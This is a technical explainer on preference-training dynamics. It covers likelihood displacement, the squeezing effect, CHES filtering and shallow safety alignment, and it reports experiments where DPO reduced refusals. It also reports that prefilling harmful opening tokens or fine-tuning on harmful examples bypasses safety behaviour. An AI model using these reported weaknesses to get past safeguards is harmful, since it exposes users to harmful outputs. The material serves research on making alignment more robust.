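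A preference that is learned easily and has a large margin at the end of one training stage won't reliably last through the next. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of models trained with DPO on one objective after another, harmlessness training on HH-RLHF eroded helpfulness preferences that the model had already learned. Only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved, and the damage was greatest among the easy pairs, those with the largest margins after the first stage. Some of the damage to easy pairs may be a statistical effect, since pairs selected for unusually large margins have further to fall.

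## How training on one pair of responses changes the probability of others

The margin can grow even as the chosen response becomes less likely, because it measures only how much that response has gained relative to the rejected one. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of the Wi-Fi refusal from −60.0 to −65.0 and that of the instructions from −58.6 to −73.6. At β = 0.1 the margin is 1.0, so the loss has fallen, yet the refusal is now about 150 times less likely than before. The probability lost by both responses has gone to responses outside the pair. This is called likelihood displacement, and its harm depends on which responses gain.

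### The three factors in an update

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how one gradient step on one example changes a model's predictions for another. For a single token, the change in log-probabilities is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\,\eta\;\mathcal A(x_o)\;\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal G(x_u,y_u)$$

Here *x_u* is the training example, *y_u* is its target, *x_o* is the observed example and η is the learning rate. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls the three factors normalisation (𝒜), similarity (𝒦) and the prediction gap (𝒢). They are easiest to understand from right to left.

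The prediction gap is the model's current probabilities minus the target probabilities, which are 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. If four tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the target is D, the gap is (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, −0.95). Because of the minus sign in the formula, training raises D's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The gap shrinks as the model learns the example.

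Similarity determines how much of this pressure carries over to the other example. It compares how the logits for the two inputs depend on the network's weights, and is large when changing the same weights affects both. If training changes only the output layer, similarity reduces to the dot product of embeddings in Im and Li's equation. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 made it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, but hardly affected its predictions for dissimilar digits.

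Normalisation turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, with each token weighted by its probability. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit change is greater than this average.

The effects of all the tokens in a response add up. DPO has two prediction gaps, one pushing the chosen response's probability up and one pushing the rejected response's down, and both are multiplied by the pair's weight σ(−m). The analysis assumes that the relative similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption directly for the digits and indirectly for language models.

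They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During SFT, the chosen responses kept becoming more likely. Rephrased versions of them rose slightly at first, because training on the chosen responses also made similar responses more likely. They fell as this effect weakened and the chosen responses took up more of the probability. Randomly reordered versions, which have little in common with normal text, fell from the start.

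The probability of chosen responses to other training questions also kept rising, even though those responses did not answer the question at hand. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause a kind of hallucination in which a model answers one question with material it learned for another.

### The squeezing effect

During DPO, every tracked kind of response became less likely, including the chosen response. The proposed explanation starts with how DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response.

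Suppose D is the rejected token and training takes a step of size one against it. The logits then change by the prediction gap. Each token's new probability is its old probability multiplied by *e* to the power of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens.

| Token | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
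| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| D (rejected) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

B and C become less likely, although the training example gives no reason to avoid them. Their logits rise, but by less than the average, which depends mostly on A. This is the squeezing effect, in which A gains more probability than D loses and the difference comes from B and C.

For a small step, a token other than the rejected one gains only if its probability *p_i* satisfies

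$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_{\text{rejected}}$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.385, so only A is above it. The threshold is high when one token dominates and when the rejected token was already unlikely. If the step pushed A down instead, the threshold would be below zero, so every other token would gain probability. With a step of size one, A would fall to 0.45, while B, C and D would rise to 0.36, 0.12 and 0.06.

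Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier of this kind, such a step always lowers the probability of the rejected option and raises the probability of the most likely remaining option. They expect this squeezing effect to be strongest in off-policy DPO, which uses responses written by people or other models. The model being trained may assign a low probability to both responses in such a pair.

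To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen responses themselves (−130 to −90). The most likely tokens reflect what the model already tends to produce and need not form a good answer, which may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases after long DPO training. Eight epochs is far longer than usual, so a normal run should produce a smaller shift.

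### When the two pushes cancel

The calculation above leaves out the pull towards the chosen response. Suppose both responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt, and training changes only the output layer. The pull towards the chosen token adds 1 to its logit and subtracts each token's current probability from that token's logit. The push against the rejected token subtracts 1 from its logit and adds the same probabilities back. The probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for the chosen token's logit and −1 for the rejected token's.

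If C is chosen over D in the example, C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.24, whereas the push against D alone would have lowered it to 0.07. The chosen token's probability rises relative to that of every alternative, so it cannot fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds throughout training on one such pair. They conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland see no contradiction between the two accounts but agree that the relationship needs more analysis.

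Training on a single pair can make its chosen response less likely only if the two responses lead into different contexts or the embeddings also change. Both conditions hold in ordinary DPO on full-length responses. Training on other pairs can also make the chosen response less likely, even with fixed embeddings, for example when a similar prompt has the opposite preference.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that differ in one word and then continue identically, such as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". Training pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after the first word of the chosen response and down after the first word of the rejected one.

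Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative", and that an update in either context changes the logits equally in both. The softmax terms differ, so they no longer cancel. A step of size one changes the logit of "sentiment" by 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and raises the logit of the alternatives, treated here as one token, by 0.2. The probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.86.

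Each shared word can lose a little probability this way, and over a long enough shared ending these losses can outweigh the gain on the word that differs. The argument depends on the shared words being more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both ended in "sentiment". Its probability fell further when the shared ending was "sentiment based on my judgement".

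### One-word answers that shift towards their opposite

Changing embeddings can cause displacement even when the context stays the same. Razin and colleagues gave three models one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on a single Persona prompt and a pair of one-word answers. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

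| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "Sure" |

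Some of these shifts are harmless, and Razin and colleagues call them benign. For example, Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but much of the probability went to the same word in lower case or after a space. They call a shift catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses. Training OLMo-1B to say "No" instead of "Never", for instance, made "Yes" more likely. Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, having many training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement happened with one example in a model of 8 billion parameters, and in models without the SFT stage.

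The explanation lies in the lists of numbers that the output layer holds for each token. When the embedding *h* of the prompt can change, DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. This changes the logit of any token *z* in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder may point towards something quite different.

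For example, suppose the lists are (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". The direction for "No" over "Never" is (1, −1). The dot products with this direction are −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the three words start at probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, half a step in this direction changes them to 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

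Training also updates the output layer, and this update favours the chosen token by an amount that grows with the squared length of the prompt's embedding. Displacement occurs when the change in the embedding outweighs this effect. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model and the words, as the table shows.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive an equation for how fast the chosen response's log-probability changes. It includes the dot product of every embedding in the chosen response with every embedding in the rejected one, as well as dot products between embeddings within the chosen response. Their coefficients can be positive or negative, but were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined. When the coefficients are positive, larger dot products with the rejected response push the chosen response's log-probability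 down, while larger dot products within the chosen response push it up.

Setting all these coefficients to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *S₊* is the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and *S₋* is the same sum for the rejected response, then

$$\text{CHES}=S_+\cdot S_--\|S_+\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. If *S₊* = (3, 1), a similar rejected response with *S₋* = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, while a dissimilar one with *S₋* = (−1, 2) scores −1 − 10 = −11.

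To test the score, the team trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses became much less likely after training on sets with high scores and more likely after training on sets with low scores. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of the embeddings at the end of the two responses.

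The plain score also depends on length. Embeddings in current models tend to have positive dot products (more than 99% are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. To avoid selecting pairs by length, Razin and colleagues define a version that uses the average embedding of each response instead of the sum.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

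Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If exactly one of the two was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, the chosen response was the one a reward model scored higher.

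For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one way of refusing over another, much like "No" over "Never". During DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of refusal, so an ordinary trade-off between the two cannot explain the drop.

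Pairs with two refusals or two harmful responses usually had higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either of these higher-scoring types alone also reduced refusals.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a variety of models caused no displacement.

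The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the training setup. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Gemma-2B-IT, in which one epoch of plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%. DPO reduced the behaviour it was meant to strengthen in both experiments, but the fall is not always as large as Razin and colleagues found. They also point out that DPO has often worked well in practice.

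### When both responses move in the same direction

A more general condition predicts when the two responses will rise or fall together. If *g_w* and *g_l* are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

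where *C* is ηβσ(−m). Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the other's gradient. The chosen response becomes less likely when *g_w · g_l* exceeds ‖*g_w*‖², and the rejected response becomes more likely when it exceeds ‖*g_l*‖². Both cannot happen at once, because the step always increases the gap between the two log-probabilities unless the gradients are identical.

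The table shows the changes, in units of *C*, when the chosen response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected response's has length 2.

| Cosine similarity of the gradients | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |

If the chosen response's gradient had length 2 and the rejected response's had length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would raise the chosen response's log-probability by 2.4 and the rejected one's by 0.6. Raising both could be dangerous if the rejected response is harmful. Training on a dataset of Reddit summaries raised both log-probabilities for Mistral-7B and lowered both for Llama-3-8B. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the longer gradient, which makes it more common for both log-probabilities to fall.

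The condition is only approximate for real training steps. In the GPT-2 experiment, the chosen responses with shared endings became less likely even though the measured gradients did not violate the condition. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation, which ignores the curvature of the loss, may be too loose there.

The same dot product also affects how fast the model learns the pair. The gap grows at a rate of ‖*g_w*‖² + ‖*g_l*‖² − 2*g_w · g_l*, so for gradients of given lengths, greater similarity means slower learning. Greater similarity also makes the probability of the chosen response more likely to fall. In the table, the case with the most similar gradients has the slowest-growing gap and is the only one where the chosen response becomes less probable.

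Pairs with similar responses can therefore be slow to learn and the most likely to shift probability in the wrong direction. Like other slowly learned pairs, they should also account for a growing share of the update as training continues. Most of the data in the refusal experiment consisted of such pairs.

### Distinguishability and CHES measure different things

CHES compares two responses to the same prompt. It therefore differs from preference distinguishability, which compares the positive and negative examples of a behaviour across many prompts and predicts learning speed in Im and Li's theory.

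The one-word case shows that CHES and distinguishability are not equivalent. When both responses are single tokens, the model predicts them from the same embedding, so *S₊* and *S₋* are equal and CHES is zero. Every pair in the Persona dataset therefore has the same CHES score, although the personas vary widely in distinguishability. CHES also cannot explain the displacement in the one-word experiments, which came from the lists of numbers in the output layer.

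CHES is more closely connected to distance for longer responses. If the average embeddings of the two responses have equal norms, the length-normalised CHES score is minus half the squared distance between them, so a high score means that these embeddings are close together. However, this is still a distance within one pair, not between two groups of examples.

The two measures can also give different predictions about which data will cause trouble. In the Wi-Fi case, similar prompts could make refusals slow to learn, but each pair could still have a low CHES score because a refusal and a set of instructions are very different responses. In another case, a model may clearly separate harmful from harmless requests while the training data contains pairs of nearly identical refusals. A developer would need to check both measures to predict both problems.

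### Reducing the unwanted shifts

Filtering by CHES addresses similarity within pairs. Another approach is to raise the probability of unlikely rejected responses before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then training with DPO as usual. DPO then causes less squeezing when it lowers the probability of the rejected responses.

ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged the resulting models against ones that had ordinary SFT on the chosen responses. Before DPO, the new method won slightly less than half the comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six epochs, 67% and 54%. The benefit is clear at four epochs, but the judges disagree about its size.

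On-policy pairs, which come from the model being trained, should also reduce squeezing because the model already gives both responses a fairly high probability. Ren and Sutherland cite earlier work in which on-policy methods often performed better, but do not measure the gain themselves. However, on-policy sampling is not sufficient. The refusal experiment used it, and refusals still fell because so many of the pairs contained two similar responses.

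Other remedies change the update itself. Adding an SFT term to the loss adds a positive multiple of ‖*g_w*‖² to the change in the chosen response's log-probability, which makes it less likely to fall. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, four methods with such a term consistently made the chosen responses more likely. They also propose dividing each gradient by its length, which, to first order, prevents the chosen response from becoming less likely and the rejected response from becoming more likely.

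Luo and colleagues instead adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. Their version, logits-SAM, first moves the output layer's weights a small distance ρ in the direction that increases the DPO loss. It then calculates the gradient at that point and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

Logits-SAM temporarily moves towards a higher DPO loss, which makes the rejected response more likely and the chosen one less likely. This shrinks the prediction gap for an unlikely rejected response, so training pushes less strongly against it. Training also pushes more strongly towards the chosen response. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM made chosen responses more likely than ordinary training did and stopped the most likely responses from becoming even more likely. It added only 2–3% to the training time.

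Adding logits-SAM to DPO raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 56.4% to 60.5% on HH-RLHF and from 34.8% to 36.6% on Reddit summaries. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%, but the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. These gains depend on choosing ρ well. On HH-RLHF, two of the three values in the main search gave a lower win rate against the SFT model than plain DPO did.

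The gains were largest in the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT, where Luo and colleagues also tried removing half of the pairs based on their CHES scores.

| Method | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

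Filtering helped more than logits-SAM did, and combining them worked much better than either alone, as one would expect if they address partly different problems. Luo and colleagues treat the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, but their theory analyses the push against a rejected token with fixed embeddings. Razin and colleagues proved that, in that setting, a complete DPO update on one pair cannot make the chosen token less likely. The theory therefore explains how logits-SAM reduces squeezing, but the evidence that it also counters displacement in full models is experimental.

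## Which parts of a response the training changes

Preference training also changes some parts of a response far more than others. When a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, most of the change is in the first few tokens, where the response begins to refuse or comply. Researchers call this shallow alignment. A model that has mainly learned how to begin a refusal may have learned little about stopping a harmful answer it has already started.

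### Measuring the change at each token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with the base models they came from. They generated harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had no working safeguards. At each position in an answer, they gave each chat model and its base model the same preceding text and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

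In the Wi-Fi example, the trained model would predict "I" as the first word of the response, while the base model would predict "First". Once the response contained a few words of instructions, the two models would predict similar continuations.

Changing only the first few words can make most responses safe, because even a base model tends to continue a refusal that has been started for it. Before safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, such as "I cannot", the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%.

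Trained models also tend to continue a harmful opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally gave no harmful answers to these instructions, but it gave one 42.1% of the time when its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first forty.

A fine-tuning experiment provides further evidence that the opening of a response matters. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. With this penalty, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

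### Where a response becomes harmful

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for this pattern. Each complete response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises average harm plus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward.

In a simple example with two-token responses, the first token complies or refuses with equal probability. If it refuses, the response remains a refusal. If it complies, the second token switches to refusing with probability 0.2, which makes the response harmless. If the second token does not switch, the response has a harm score of 1.

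Young's analysis follows the expected harm as the response unfolds. After *t* tokens, this is the average harm over all the ways the model might finish:

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

Before the first token, the expected harm in the example is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A refusal lowers it to 0, while a compliant opening raises it to 0.8, after which the second token moves it to 0 or 1.

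Each token changes the expected harm by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The first token changes it by +0.4 or −0.4. After a compliant opening, the second changes it by +0.2 with probability 0.8 or by −0.8 with probability 0.2. These changes average to zero because the expected harm before each token is already an average over every possible next token.

Harm information is the average squared change, Iₜ = 𝔼[Δₜ²]. For the first token it is 0.4² = 0.16. For the second, the average squared change is 0.16 after a compliant opening and 0 after a refusal, so harm information is 0.08 on average. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so harm information across positions adds up to the variance of harm, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

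The gradient of average harm splits up by position in the same way:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance compares the possible tokens at position *t*, given the text so far. It is large if the tokens that a weight change would make more likely also lead to more harm. It is zero if every possible token leads to the same expected harm. A similar covariance, calculated over whole responses, determines which behaviours RLHF amplifies.

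To derive this formula, Young starts from the standard result that the gradient is the average of harm times ∇log π(y), and writes both factors as sums over positions. Their product pairs the change in expected harm at each position with the log-probability gradient at every position. Only the pairs with matching positions remain after averaging, because changes at earlier positions are already fixed when the model chooses the current token, and changes at later positions average to zero.

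In the example, the gradient for the first token is how much average harm falls per unit decrease in the logit for complying. The gradient for the second token is how much average harm falls per unit increase in the logit for reversing. The table gives both gradients for several starting probabilities.

| Chance of compliant opening | Chance of reversal | Harm information, first token | Harm information, second token | Gradient, first token | Gradient, second token |
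|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.248 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

With no reversals, the first token determines the outcome and the second gets no training signal. Young proves more generally that, in a response of any length, if the first *k* tokens determine the harm score, every later position has zero harm information and contributes nothing to the gradient of average harm. The smallest such *k* is called the harm horizon.

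If later tokens still have a small influence on harm, the gradient at position t is at most proportional to the square root of that position's harm information, Iₜ. Young also shows that when the KL penalty weight β is large, the optimal model's KL divergence from the base model at that position is at most proportional to Iₜ/β². Positions with little harm information should therefore stay close to the base model.

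The last row of the table shows another reason why training may change late tokens slowly. Once the model rarely opens with compliance, training has few chances to teach it to refuse after a compliant opening. The second token's gradient falls to a fiftieth of its value in the first row, although a compliant opening still leads to harm 80% of the time. Qi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for RLHF. A model that almost always opens with a refusal produces few harmful openings of its own, so training hardly ever penalises what would have followed them.

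### Confident continuations in SFT and DPO

Young's gradient formula averages over responses sampled from the model, as RLHF does. SFT and DPO train on fixed responses, and their losses act on every token in them. DPO lowers the probability of the late tokens in a rejected harmful answer, so the zero-gradient result does not apply directly to its updates.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a different reason why these methods might also mainly change the opening. Once a response has started, the base model may already assign a high probability to its continuation, which leaves a small prediction gap and gives training little effect. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.2, SFT raises its logit with a force of 0.8. For a later token with a probability of 0.99, the force is 0.01. DPO's push against a rejected token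 shrinks in the same way, so a harmful continuation with a probability near 1 is also hard to make less likely.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\big\|< C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where *C* limits how strongly the logits respond to the network's weights. They then prove that late predictions stay close to the base model's over several gradient steps. However, the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total. It therefore says little about long or aggressive training.

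The confidence assumption is also stronger than Lyu and colleagues' measurements support. They recorded the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is *C*, which no longer implies a small gradient. An average of 0.5 could still include many nearly certain tokens, and Lyu and colleagues present the data only as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

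The two explanations predict changes to different tokens. A refusal can continue in many harmless ways after "I can't help with that", so the choice of wording there may not affect harm and may get no signal from Young's objective. SFT would still train the model towards the wording in its examples wherever the model gave that wording a low probability.

### Position or decision?

Both explanations attribute changes in a response's opening to what usually happens there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the pattern to position itself. It argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through longer contexts.

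One way to separate these explanations is to move the decision later in the response. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShallowDefend* by having models write an assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. They compared the models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them the same instructions both times. The KL divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually fell afterwards.

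This result favours Young's account over one based on position alone. If early positions always received the most training, the peak should have stayed at the first tokens. The decision also strongly influenced the reply. Even before training, forcing the model to write "refuse" produced a safe reply in every case. In another experiment, removing the decision line from the format damaged safety more than any other change the team tested.

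Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards also changes predictions at only some token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base models with versions trained this way. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and more than 98% under another method, SimpleRL. The DAPO runs had no KL penalty, so most predictions can stay almost the same without a penalty on drift.

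### Training on the first half of each response

If early tokens contain most of the information about which response people prefer, later tokens may add little. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals* by cutting off the ends of both responses in each pair. They trained Gemma-2B reward models on the shortened responses and evaluated them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

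| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Half of each response was usually enough to match the full data. The result for SHP suggests that this also holds for text that language models didn't write. But the effect varied widely between types of task. With Skywork, keeping half of each response lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%. RLHFlow's improvement came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%.

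DPO gave similar results. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full Skywork responses raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%, but training on only the first quarter lowered it slightly, to 21.1%. On general instructions, a separate DPO-trained model also differed from its reference policy mainly in the early tokens, so the pattern is not limited to refusals.

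These experiments support a weaker claim than that of shallow safety alignment. Half of a long answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and in the same study, much shorter excerpts lost information about truthfulness. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback's truthfulness labels was 85% accurate with full responses, 84% with the first 40% of each response and 64% with the first 10%. An answer can begin well and contain a false claim near the end. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

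### Is shallow alignment optimal?

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to standard objectives when harm has a short horizon, so better optimisation or more data cannot fix it. This follows if later tokens cannot affect the harm score, but not if they just rarely affect it.

The formula for the optimum, π*, shows the difference. In the two-token example, suppose the harmful response earns one point less reward than the harmless ones, and β is 0.5. The optimum multiplies the odds of each harmless response relative to the harmful one by *e*², or about 7.4. The chance of a compliant opening falls from 50% to 24%, and the chance of reversing after one rises from 20% to 65%. At β = 0.1, a reversal that originally followed one in a thousand compliant openings would follow about 96% of them.

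If the reward treats a late refusal as harmless, the optimal policy refuses more often at the start and also recovers more often later, so it is not shallow. Young's result that KL divergence follows harm information relies on an approximation for large β, but the RLHF and DPO runs described earlier mostly used values of 0.5 or less. The approximation also averages over openings that the model is likely to produce. The measurements on Llama-2 and Gemma used harmful answers that those models would rarely begin, so low average divergence does not explain why the models changed so little on those answers.

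In these cases, shallow alignment seems to be more a failure to reach the optimum than a property of the optimum. When the model rarely starts by complying, as in the last row of the table of gradients, training has few chances to reward it for changing course. Young's conclusion would still hold if the reward model gave a response the same low score whether or not the response later changed course. Young notes that a reward model trained on limited data may have such a harm horizon.

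Whether a response is harmful sometimes depends on its later tokens. A response to an innocent-looking question could become dangerous only at a particular detail, and an answer's honesty may depend on a claim in its last sentence. In such cases, Young's own formula gives the strongest signal to the later tokens.

Late tokens also change more than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Bach and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.5 later. Young shows that this can happen because all positions share the same weights, so training the opening also alters later predictions. Beyond the harm horizon, these incidental changes are uncorrelated with harm.

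But some evidence suggests that the later changes also affect safety. Bach and colleagues exaggerated the differences between the trained and base models' predictions at every step of generation. When they supplied four tokens of a harmful answer as the start of the response, this reduced the rate of harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2%. Such a large effect would be hard to explain if the differences after the opening were unrelated to harm, although the first few tokens after the supplied text may account for much of it.

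A model may also represent harm internally without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model partway through a harmful response can start refusing again if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is inserted at that point. The model's embeddings of harmful and harmless responses at that marker become easier to separate as the response gets longer. So even if training changes a model's predictions only slightly late in a response, the model may still have the information it needs to stop.

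### Training models to recover

Young's proposed solution adds a second penalty to the objective. Developers choose a set of harmful openings and a set of recovery tokens that might begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". At each position, the penalty is proportional to the probability that the model does not produce a recovery token. Because developers supply the openings, they can keep training the model to recover even when it would no longer produce such openings itself.

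For a given opening beyond the harm horizon, the optimal chance of recovery is

$$P(\text{recover})=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\Big)$$

where *p₀* is the base model's chance of recovery, μ is the strength of the penalty, and γ is at most 1 and can make the penalty weaker at later positions. With μ = 5 and γ = 1, a recovery chance of 1% rises to 60%. If γ is 0.98, the chance at the hundredth token rises only to about 2%. A smaller *p₀* also requires a stronger penalty. At 0.01%, a μ of 5 raises the chance to just 1.5%.

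Extending recovery to more positions moves the model further from the base model overall, which could reduce its other abilities. Young also acknowledges that stopping partway through a response can be worse than finishing it and adding context. The paper contains no experiments with the new objective, but other researchers have tested training methods based on the same idea.

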